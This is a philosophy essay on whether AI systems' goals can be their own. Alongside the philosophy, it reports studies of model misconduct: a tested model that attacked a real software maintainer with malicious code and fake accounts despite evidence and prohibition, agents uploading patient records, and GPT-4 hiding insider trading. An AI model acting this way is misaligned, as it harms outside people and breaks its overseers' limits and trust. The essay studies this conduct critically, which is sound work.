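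This is an attractive description of human life, and it rejects the finality argument's assumption of a single final goal. But a machine needs a way to settle conflicts between its goals. If it gives honesty a fixed weight of 0.7 and paper clips a fixed weight of 0.3, the weighted total is in effect a single goal, and the machine has the same reason as before to protect it. If it settles conflicts at random, the outcome isn't a choice in any interesting sense. Wolfendale needs a third option, in which the machine revises the weights for reasons, but he doesn't explain how this would work, even though he criticises other philosophers for leaving the mechanism of choice unexplained. He does think models that reason in intermediate steps are real progress, because he thinks language is the medium in which we reflect on our own thinking. But he connects this progress with better problem-solving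 and says it does not amount to autonomy.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a fully autonomous machine would also be a moral one. He counts behaviour as action if we can explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation. A household robot, however, might leave the dishes unwashed and, when asked why, say that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. Hooker thinks that if the robot could regularly give such reasons, it would be rational even for an owner who knew its program thoroughly to treat it as an agent.

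He then argues from reasons to ethics:

1. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply.
2. So I must be able to suppose that everyone with my reasons acts as I do, without defeating my purpose.
3. Lying because it is convenient fails this test. If everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies.
4. My reasons are then incoherent and can't explain what I did, so my lie was not an action at all.

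It follows that all real actions are ethical, and that a machine which always acted autonomously would never do wrong. The last step is hard to accept. A swindler who spends months planning a fraud has reasons that explain her behaviour, including her expectation that most other people will be honest. Her plan may be unfair, and she may be unable to will that everyone adopt it, but it is still intelligible. If her fraud was not an action, it is unclear what we are blaming her for.

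Hooker tentatively suggests building such a machine by training a neural network to produce reasons for its outputs and then applying ethical tests to those reasons. This mechanism would work only if the reasons actually produced the behaviour, and a network could learn to give respectable explanations for whatever it was going to do anyway. Hooker also says that the machine would never reprogram itself to escape ethics, because doing so would be unethical, which is the finality argument with morality as the goal instead of paper clips.

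Hooker expects autonomous machines to "strive to accomplish the goals we implant in their circuitry", provided that the goals are ethical. He thinks they can keep these goals, rather than choose their own, without losing autonomy, because nature and society supply our goals too. Totschnig would expect a general intelligence to ask what justified the goals and perhaps to replace them.

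## Does a goal have to be chosen to be one's own?

Hooker remarks that nature and society supply our goals too. This is a version of the *parity objection* to the claim that machines only pursue ends they are given. Evolution gave people hunger, fear and affection for their children, and they learned much of what else they want from parents, teachers and neighbours. If a goal that came from elsewhere cannot be one's own, people have no goals of their own either.

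One could accept this conclusion, but most critics of machine autonomy want to keep the contrast between people and machines, so they need some feature that makes a goal a person's own and that machines lack. Philosophers have looked for such a feature since the early 1970s, mostly without thinking about machines, to explain what is wrong with addiction and brainwashing.

Two cases help to compare their answers. Nora's parents praised her for owning up to things and were upset when she lied. At 30 she can explain why honesty matters, admits that it is sometimes cruel, and has restated her rule to allow surprise parties. A company trained a language model to value honesty by rewarding truthful answers. Neither Nora nor the model chose to begin valuing honesty, but the model can also defend it, criticise it, and restate it to allow writing fiction.

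### Wanting to have a desire

The best-known answer comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires, which he calls *second-order desires*. A therapist, for example, might want to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. A second-order desire is a *second-order volition* if the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

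Frankfurt calls a being without second-order volitions a *wanton*. It doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. He puts animals and very young children in this class, but a wanton may also deliberate skilfully about how to get what it wants.

Frankfurt illustrates the distinction with three drug addicts who all have cravings they cannot resist. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, the willing addict has made the desire his own, although he could not have got rid of it. So a person can own a desire without having chosen it. Frankfurt even allows that someone else may be responsible for a person's having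 a free will.

Watson objects that second-order desires are only further desires, and that a person could be as indifferent to them as the wanton is to his cravings. He thinks the important distinction is between wanting and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life.

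On this account, the attitudes that upbringing leaves behind aren't always values. Someone who learned as a child that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in her marriage. In Watson's terms, she has an aversion to divorce but no longer values avoiding it.

### Who endorses the endorsement?

Suppose Nora wants to tell the truth, and wants that desire to be the one that moves her. If the first desire is hers only because of the second, what makes the second hers? A third desire, about the second, would raise the same question, and so would any further one. Stopping at any level seems arbitrary, but nobody can have an endless series of desires.

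Frankfurt replies that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels of desire, because she has decided that there is nothing further to ask. This describes how people stop questioning their desires, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes a desire one's own, because successful brainwashing may leave its victim with no doubts.

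Watson proposes a different stopping point. A person can reject any one of her values, but only by relying on others, so if she stepped back from all of them at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge. If Nora came to think honesty overrated, it would be because she cared about, say, kindness or loyalty. This seems a better answer than decisiveness because it explains why questioning has to stop somewhere while leaving every value open to question. Sarah Buss thinks all theories based on endorsement still face the regress, but Mitchell-Yellin's *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (2014) defends Watson's version against her.

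According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the only plausible candidate for a desire that nobody can disown is the desire to govern oneself. But this desire would lie behind everything a self-governing person does, even when she fails to govern herself, so it can't distinguish the actions she governs from those she doesn't.

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, turns the regress into an argument against self-determination as such. His topic is moral responsibility, but the central steps concern how people come to be as they are:

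1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for the action, she must be truly responsible for being like that.
3. She must therefore have chosen to be like that, using some principles of choice, P1.
4. She must also have chosen P1, using earlier principles, P2, and so on without end.

Strawson concludes that true self-determination would require a person to complete an infinite series of choices. He also argues, more simply, that heredity and early experience made us what we initially were, and shaped both how we later tried to change ourselves and how far we succeeded. Chance events may also have contributed, but nobody is responsible for those either. Strawson allows that people change, but denies that they can become the ultimate source of what they are.

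Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense supports the demand for self-creation in some places and contradicts it in others. Whether people have enough freedom without self-creation is the general problem of free will, not one specific to machines. The parity objection requires only that Nora is no more the ultimate source of her honesty than the model is of its own, so a critic who wants to exclude only machines needs a standard other than self-creation.

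### How the value got there

Many philosophers think that Frankfurt was wrong to ignore where a desire came from. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr) reproduces a case by Alfred Mele that shows why. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who had worked at becoming wholehearted about cruelty. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and she kills him.

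Sally endorses her desire as fully as Chuck endorses his, yet hers seems to be more the psychologists' work than her own. Frankfurt did not accept this. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Frankfurt wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Her new values seem no more her own than Sally's, although nobody intended her to have them. If so, pointing out that developers have intentions and evolution doesn't is not enough to answer the parity objection. Nora's parents had intentions too. A better explanation of what went wrong for both Sally and Natalie is that the change bypassed their capacity to assess and control their values.

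Mele's own condition is narrower. He holds that a person does not act freely, and is not responsible, if:

1. for years her values ruled out even wanting to do this kind of thing;
2. she was morally responsible for having those values;
3. recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly transformed them; and
4. as a result, either she could not intentionally have done otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could not, or she could have done so only because of other values that the manipulators implanted.

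The condition rules out only a certain kind of past, so a person with no past at all can meet it. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and can shed any of them at will. He isn't sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees no reason she couldn't possess her values autonomously from the start.

*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Mäkelä and Hakli, 2016) uses Mele's approach to argue that even if robots had all the capacities that moral agency usually requires, their history as products of engineering would undermine their autonomy. This conclusion is hard to derive from the four conditions above, because a new robot has no long-standing values for anyone to reverse and so resembles Athena more than Sally.

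It also resembles Ernie, another of Mele's inventions. A goddess creates Ernie as a zygote, knowing exactly what he will do thirty years later. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for it. But De Marco and Cyr point out that a theory based on bypassing can't distinguish him from anyone else in a deterministic universe, because the goddess finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. If design alone made a being's ends not its own, bypassing couldn't be the reason.

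### Ownership without approval

Sarah Buss avoids the regress by denying that a person has to do anything to make her motives her own. In *Autonomous Action* (Buss, 2012), she objects that most theories treat autonomous people as super agents, whose autonomous actions express their agency more perfectly than their other actions do. She thinks autonomous people are distinguished instead by a "nonagential" role they play in forming their intentions.

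On Buss's account, as Taylor (2015) explains in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, a person's action is autonomous unless a human malfunction, or a symptom of one, decisively shaped the intention behind it. Blindness or a well-managed disease therefore need not undermine autonomy. Taylor gives the example of Mary, a normally pleasant colleague who one morning answers his greeting with a rude remark. "She doesn't usually act like this" is a good excuse if something like illness or depression caused the remark, but a poor one if it means only that she acted out of character, since people can do that autonomously.

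Buss's account involves no act of approval, so nothing needs further approval. But it depends heavily on the idea of malfunction. Manipulators might give someone new values that left her healthy, cheerful and able to meet all her basic needs, and it isn't obvious that those values would be hers. Taylor thinks Buss has to add an account of how autonomy develops from childhood, and suggests one by Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers that treats a child's first values differently from those she acquires later.

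### Nora and the model compared

The table applies each test to the two cases. It also includes a test from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, which requires a person's motives to respond to her own reasoning.

| Test | Nora | The model | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants honesty to be what moves it to act | Passes | Passes if it has second-order volitions | Whether it has such volitions, wherever they came from |
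| Judges honesty part of a good and defensible life, and acts on that judgement | Passes | Passes if its judgements guide its conduct | The link between judgement and conduct |
| Could revise the value by reasoning about it | Passes | Passes if its criticisms can change what it does | The power to revise |
| No sudden reversal of long-standing values it was responsible for | Passes | Passes | Nothing |
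| No bypassing of its capacity to assess values | Passes in part | Probably fails | How the teaching worked |
| No decisive influence from human malfunction | Passes | Doesn't apply | Being human |
| Is the ultimate source of what it is | Fails | Fails | Nothing |

The model's eloquence is weaker evidence than it looks. Frankfurt's wanton can reason very well, so defending, criticising and restating honesty does not show that the model cares whether it acts on honesty or on a tendency to please people when the two conflict. Watson's test seems well suited to language models, since it depends on what a being would articulate in a cool moment. But he adds that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, that would be evidence that she did not hold it. The same doubts could arise about Nora, who might only be repeating respectable opinions, but we usually dismiss them because we have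 seen how she behaves.

On the third test, it matters whether criticism has any effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose indoctrination took away her ability to question her attitudes, so that she would in effect be governed by her "programmers". A model that can question honesty is not obviously in her position. However, if Nora decides that honesty has an exception, she will normally still think so next week. A model may reach the same conclusion in one conversation and, unless it keeps a record, return to its original view in the next.

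The bypassing test provides the strongest argument against machine autonomy. Before developers reward a model for honesty, it has usually learned enough from human writing to produce arguments for and against it. The rewards then change its network directly, whether or not it would have accepted any argument for the change. In this respect the model is more like Sally than Ernie, who had no capacities yet to bypass. By contrast, when Nora was twelve, she could ask why lying was wrong, and her parents sometimes had to give her a better answer.

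This difference is one of degree, though. Nora's parents praised and scolded her long before she could assess what they said. Mele imagines a nice little boy, Mickey, who is not yet responsible for anything when manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight. He thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey for his next unkind act, partly because the boy had earlier changed his behaviour after seeing its consequences, and so had some control over his old values. A model that learns from the results of its own outputs may have contributed to its values in a similarly modest way. Developers could increase that contribution by asking the model what it thinks of a value and letting its objections affect the next round of training.

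Buss's test separates the two cases most clearly, but only because it is limited to human beings. One could extend it to machines by asking whether a model is malfunctioning. If its makers set the standard for malfunctioning, a model they wanted to be honest seems to pass too easily. If the standard has to come from the system's own organisation, the test becomes the argument from self-maintenance.

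### Does training explain the value away?

A critic might reply that this comparison already concedes too much. Training explains why the model speaks up for honesty, so there is no need to suppose that it values anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments of this kind. (Two of the four work at Google, which makes language models.) They hold that an explanation by training undermines an explanation in terms of mental states only if two conditions hold:

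- *Competition*: accepting one explanation requires rejecting the other.
- *Better explanation*: the explanation by training is the better of the two.

The first condition often fails. A neuroscientist can explain why Nora confessed to a mistake by describing what happened in her brain, but most people don't conclude that she confessed for no reason. Likewise, a model may have acquired a mental capacity through training. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logical task, so a model trained to predict words might learn to reason. A model may also have come to value honesty through rewards, as Nora did through praise.

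The second condition is also harder to meet than it seems. An explanation by training is simpler because it doesn't mention mental states, but "it was trained to predict text" fits anything the model might write, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will write next. "It values honesty" does help with prediction. For example, if a kettle has a known fault and a customer asks a shop's chatbot about it, a chatbot that values honesty should disclose the fault. If it doesn't, there is reason to doubt that it values honesty.

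Where a model's words come from can still matter. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that models' reports of conscious experience are a plausible exception, because the training text contained so many human reports that a model would probably produce them whether or not it was conscious. The model's *defence* of honesty has much the same problem. It has learned from many human essays and could probably write an equally good defence of tact or military glory. But imitating essays would not by itself explain why it admits the kettle's fault when a lie would please the customer. The rewards might explain that, but they may have done so by teaching the model to value honesty.

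Grzankowski and colleagues defend only a "modest inflationism", which allows us to attribute states such as beliefs and desires to language models on undemanding accounts of those states. They are more cautious about consciousness and rational deliberation. On one undemanding account, a desire is an internal state with the right content and the right effects on behaviour. The argument therefore helps to show that a model might have a desire to be honest, but it gives less support to the claim that the model wants this desire to prevail over others, as Frankfurt would require, or that it judges honesty to be worth pursuing, as Watson would.

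### What each side would have to give up

De Marco and Cyr describe a series of cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom that shows how hard it is to draw a line between manipulation and ordinary causes. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, and he decides to kill someone called White. In the second, they programme him in advance to reason like that. In the third, a selfish society brings him up to do so, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't in the last. Michael McKenna thinks we should instead start with the last case, leave open whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and then leave it open in the other cases too.

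The parity objection can also lead to opposite conclusions. If training and upbringing don't differ in any important way, someone who starts by denying that the model's honesty is its own will end up denying that Nora's honesty is hers, while someone who starts by accepting that Nora's honesty is her own will end up admitting that the model's might be too.

Each requirement a critic of machines might use to avoid both results has a drawback. Requiring a being to be its own ultimate source excludes every machine and every person. A ban on bypassing excludes many present models, but it also counts against whatever Nora absorbed before she could question it, and a machine that had a say in its own training might pass. Requiring membership of a living species would exclude all computers but not healthy adults. However, the critic could then no longer say that machines fall short because they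 don't determine their own ends, since this test can count a person's ends as her own whether or not she ever approved of them.

If endorsing a goal is enough to make it a machine's own, then Sally's murderous values were her own by the next morning. Watson doubts that Frankfurt's conditions could disqualify the contented, conditioned citizens of *Brave New World*, and concedes that his own theory has the same weakness. A company could train a model to want to please its customers and to be delighted that it wants this. On Frankfurt's account, the model's servility would then be its own, as the willing addict's craving is his. Anyone who finds that incredible will want to add a condition about how values are acquired, and will then have to explain why Nora's childhood meets it.

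## What tests of AI systems show about where their goals come from

A model that can write a good essay on honesty may still lie when lying would help it finish a task. Researchers therefore test what AI systems do as well as what they say, and some of these tests bear on where a system's goals come from.

The tests address three questions: whether a system uses means that nobody asked for, as a coding agent does if it weakens a test; whether it finds something to do when it has no task; and whether it keeps a goal when its setting changes or someone tells it to stop. The answers can differ for the same system. An agent that weakens tests might do nothing without a task, and one that starts a project overnight might drop it as soon as its user asks for something else.

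### Choosing which potion to brew

Most experiments give a model a goal and measure how well it performs. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose the goal. It adapts a game that 175 people had played in an earlier study. The player is an alchemist's apprentice who can brew six potions, each from two or four ingredients in the right order. On every turn the player picks a potion, guesses the recipe and learns whether the guess was right.

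After a short practice round with assigned potions, players had 144 turns on which they could choose any potion. A surprise test then covered each of the six potions four times. The human players received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so they largely chose for themselves to learn them. Five language models played a text version 50 times each. One of them was Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments to predict what people do.

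| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes when choosing freely | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipes in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Same potion as on the previous turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions chosen (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

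Entropy here is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of turns a player spends on each potion. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and log 6 ≈ 1.79 for one who divides the turns equally among all six.

People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in rotation. GPT-5 usually found one recipe that worked and kept brewing that potion. Its median score in the surprise test was about one in six, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe. In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, and it kept choosing that potion even though it hardly ever brewed anything successfully.

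Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as student participants, did little to make them choose as people do. The main differences also remained when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words. The models tested date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

The experiment shows that a model can select a goal when asked to. However, the researchers fixed the six options and told the models to choose among them, so Gransche and Hood could say that the models were only picking sub-tasks within an assigned game. Choosing as people do also doesn't make a goal one's own. Gemini's choices were much more like people's than Claude's were, but it would be strange to conclude that only Gemini had goals of its own, since a person who brewed the same potion all afternoon would still be doing what she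 had chosen to do.

The results are more relevant to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account, which requires an agent's goals to depend on its individual experience. Gemini seems to have switched between potions as it learned their recipes, which meets part of that condition. But the account also requires an agent to form new goals, and the game did not allow this.

### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed the list of options as well. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the software started the next cycle with that note. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but could not act on anything else. Their instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

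In seven of the 18 runs, the agents carried out projects. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 set out to build a knowledge base, began with ant colonies, and devised an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with "negative pheromones". It then wrote a program to test the idea and checked the code for bugs. In another seven runs the agents philosophised about their own nature, and in the other four they experimented on their own thinking. In one of those four, a Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes first instead, and decided that in future it would predict only the type of action it would take.

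GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each stuck to one pattern in all three of its runs, while Grok 4 followed a different one each time. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and architecture, and does not take them as signs of real self-awareness.

Nobody asked for negative pheromones, so this is good evidence that agents can generate specific goals that no user supplied. The idea also grew out of the agent's own earlier work, which is close to what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mean by an authentic goal. But the agents were told in the same prompt that each was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing for ten cycles would have been disobeying. The ant project therefore resembles the tasks that Pianca and Santucci's robots set themselves when their designers tell them to be curious.

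*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that also sets its own tasks, though it still receives prompts and feedback from a user. The paper treats an agent that solves a given task as only a sophisticated tool, and treats it as a qualitative change when an agent designs its own tasks and continues to exist after completing them. This does change what the software does, but Jaeger would not find the change significant, because the agent still has nothing at stake.

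### An attack that nobody requested

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

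The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this mistake explained the attack. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the attack.

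With about four additions, the model more often than not described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's arguments were also one-sided. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but they admit that this is hard to establish, partly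 because they lack detailed information about the model's training.

Eight models also went through 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in at most 1 per cent. The low figures may not mean those three models are better behaved, because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment.

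Acting wrongly in pursuit of an assigned goal does not show that a system has a goal of its own. A courier who runs red lights to deliver a parcel by noon has chosen a means that nobody approved, but the dispatcher set the deadline. Similarly, AISI gave Mythos 5 the goal of retrieving the data, and the attack was a step towards it. The replays fit this explanation fairly well. Evidence of harm did not stop the model, but an explicit prohibition did in 22 of 25 samples, so the limits of the task seem to have affected its behaviour more than the maintainer's interests did.

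Those who think that machines pursue only the final goals people give them can therefore accept these results. Goddu, Noë and Thompson have a harder time maintaining that language models do nothing at all, because Mythos 5 was doing something that someone had to stop. The model also judged that the attack was harmful, but this judgement did not govern what it did during a long task, which counts against it on Watson's test.

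### How stable are a model's preferences?

A lasting preference would be better evidence of a goal than a single episode. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers. Many earlier studies had only asked models what they would prefer, but this one made them do, or at least start, whichever task they chose.

In one experiment, models could do a shorter or a longer version of the same task. Most chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Some were "leisure" questions, which the researchers had written by working backwards from what models produced when they were free to write anything. Nearly every model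 preferred the leisure questions to all other kinds. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. A third experiment offered professional tasks, and models generally preferred technical work to real estate.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences *emergent* because training objectives do not easily explain them. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, which makes a preference against such tasks hard to explain. But a preference that the objective does not explain may still come from training, as did the CoinRun agents' preference for the right-hand end of the level. Models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who dislike tedious work. The leisure result may also partly measure one tendency twice, since the questions came from what models already tended to write.

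Other experiments have changed features of a choice that should not matter. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. Several families of models often changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, especially for periods of one to five years. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' investment choices were largely coherent and rarely cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), but that economically irrelevant features could still affect them.

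The largest of these studies, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. The models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. For example, a model might always rank saving a forest above building a museum, but treat the forest as worth two museums in one context and ten in another.

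Results like these support the cautious view of Grzankowski and colleagues that some desires can be attributed to language models. They also fit the view of Abel and colleagues, since the strength of a preference depends on the context in which an observer measures it. They count against applying the finality argument to present models, because a system with a single well-defined final goal should trade one thing off against another at the same rate wherever it is deployed.

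None of this bears directly on self-determination. People mostly don't choose to find alphabetical sorting dull, even if they dislike it all their lives. These experiments also did not test whether a model would keep to a preference against instructions, because the models were allowed to choose. The three attacks despite a prohibition are closer to such a test, but AISI had assigned the goal.

### "Intrinsic" misalignment

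Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tried to isolate bad behaviour that comes from the agent itself. They define *intrinsic value misalignment* by two conditions on the situation and one on the result. The scenario contains nothing malicious, the agent is working reliably and nobody has tampered with it, and yet it takes an action outside the set of ethical ones:

f(s) ∈ A \ A₊

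Here f is the agent, s is the scenario, A is the set of all possible actions and A₊ is the set of ethical ones. In one example, an agent is summarising patient records for a hospital while an ambulance is on its way and a doctor is asking for the next summary. The agent can summarise the records itself or upload them to an outside service. If it uploads them to save time, it is intrinsically misaligned.

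Across 21 models, agents took risky actions in 20.9 per cent of scenarios on average. The rate was 41.5 per cent in scenarios about leaking sensitive data and 0.3 per cent in those about blackmail. As with Mythos 5, conduct differed from judgement. GPT-4.1 approved of the risky action in 3.25 per cent of cases when asked only whether it was ethical, but took such actions about 20 per cent of the time when it worked as an agent.

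Chen and colleagues infer by elimination that a motive is "intrinsic", or supplied by the agent. If neither the input nor a fault explains the behaviour, they attribute it to the agent's preferences, values or hidden objectives. But they had listed five motives in advance, including seeking power, minimising effort and resisting shutdown, and had a language model write scenarios around each one, with facts that might prompt a particular risky action. They also gave the intended motive to the model that judged the results. Their rate of 26 per cent for minimising effort therefore means that agents took risky actions in 26 per cent of the scenarios about shortcuts. It doesn't show that the agents acted from a desire to avoid effort.

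A simpler explanation for the hospital case is that the agent was trying too hard to do what the doctor wanted. Chen and colleagues' reading of 20 failures supports this, since they found that the agent put a secondary aim such as speed ahead of safety in 16 of them. How they described the agent also mattered. GPT-4.1 took risky actions in 25.75 per cent of scenarios when they described it as tolerant of risk, and in 17 per cent when they described it as averse to risk. But 17 per cent is still a lot, so the description can't be the whole explanation.

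The study gives good reason not to assume that a harmless request will produce harmless behaviour, which supports people who want to keep control over agents. It also offers some evidence that agents weigh considerations. In 20 runs where an agent considered a risky action but did not take it, the most common reason was that safety mattered more. Gransche also requires that an agent consider its final goal and be able to reject it, but none of the scenarios called for that.

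### Who supplied the objective?

A system's behaviour can be consistent with more than one goal, as the thermostat's was. Even when the goal is clear, its source may not be. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines this problem for deception.

He imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it will announce that it is going to trade on inside information, and the second whether it will announce that it is going to admit this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and keep quiet. That looks deceitful, but nothing in the program selects the concealment because it would mislead anyone. Shkolnikov identifies four mistakes that observers can make about language models:

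- *Deferred commitment* is treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Suppose a model secretly "chooses" a number, and the software removes all randomness until someone asks what it was. Every repetition of the game reaches that question in exactly the same state. If the answers then differ, the model had not settled on any of them beforehand.
- *Selection misattribution* is treating an output as what the model favoured. A model may score the truthful answer higher, but random selection among possible words may still produce the false one.
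- *Utility misattribution* is assuming that a model favours a falsehood because it misleads. To check, one can compare how readily the model denies a trade it made, which protects its gains, and confesses to one it did not make, which gains nothing.
- *Emergence misattribution* is crediting the model with a strategy or objective that its prompt, its role or its training supplied.

In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform. It traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Nobody told it to lie, but the prompt supplied the role and the pressure. A model can act this way by working out what such a character would do, without having an objective of its own. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener but did not devise the deception.

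In his own experiments with two families of models, some apparently deceptive behaviour lacked the expected mechanism. He does not conclude that models never deceive, and he also found evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for misleading answers. He claims only that even a real deceptive mechanism doesn't show where the objective came from.

This objection to inferring an independent goal from role-play is convincing, and it also applies to Szeider's agents and the hospital assistant. It is less convincing when Shkolnikov counts training as an outside source alongside the prompt. Researchers can test a model without the prompt, but without training there is no model to test. If everything a model learned in training belongs to someone else, no experiment could find an objective that belongs to the model, and the parity objection applies again.

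### What evidence would be needed

Suppose that an agent keeps returning to a study of ant colonies, and researchers want to know whether this is its own goal. They could proceed in five steps:

1. Change the order and wording of its options, to check that it isn't responding to the layout.
2. Change what its actions lead to. If it stops doing something that no longer helps it learn about ants, then learning about ants was probably the aim.
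3. Remove or reverse the prompt, the role and any hints from an operator, and see whether the agent still goes back to the ants.
4. Search its training data and rewards for a source, and train a similar model without that source for comparison.
5. Offer it a good reason to give up the project and, on another occasion, an equally forceful bad one. If only the good reason changes what it does, and the change lasts, then its own assessment has some control over the goal.

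The existing studies cover parts of the first three steps. The fourth usually requires a developer's cooperation, and none of these studies attempted the fifth for a final goal.

An agent that passed all five would seriously challenge Gransche's view that no machine can judge a purpose and reject it. Butlin would probably have called it an agent after the second step, if it had learned to use the effects of its actions. Hood would still ask whether the laboratory could replace the agent's standard of success, and Jaeger would ask whether the agent produced and repaired itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would ask whether anyone could revoke its mandate.

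These writers could agree about everything the agent would do in every possible situation and still disagree about whether the project was its own, because they mean different things by "its own". If a critic says that an agent's goal is its own when the agent can give it up for good reasons, the fifth step can prove her wrong about a particular machine. It can't prove Hood or Jaeger wrong, because Hood would need to see the laboratory's contracts and access rights, and Jaeger would need to know what the machine is made of and what keeps it running.

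## Does responsibility need self-determination?

A business that has lost money to someone else's AI agent will probably care more about who will pay than about whose project the agent was pursuing. Calling the agent "autonomous" can do harm here, because it suggests that the machine is to blame rather than the people who built or used it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, mentioned the case and found no example of a defendant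 succeeding with such an argument.

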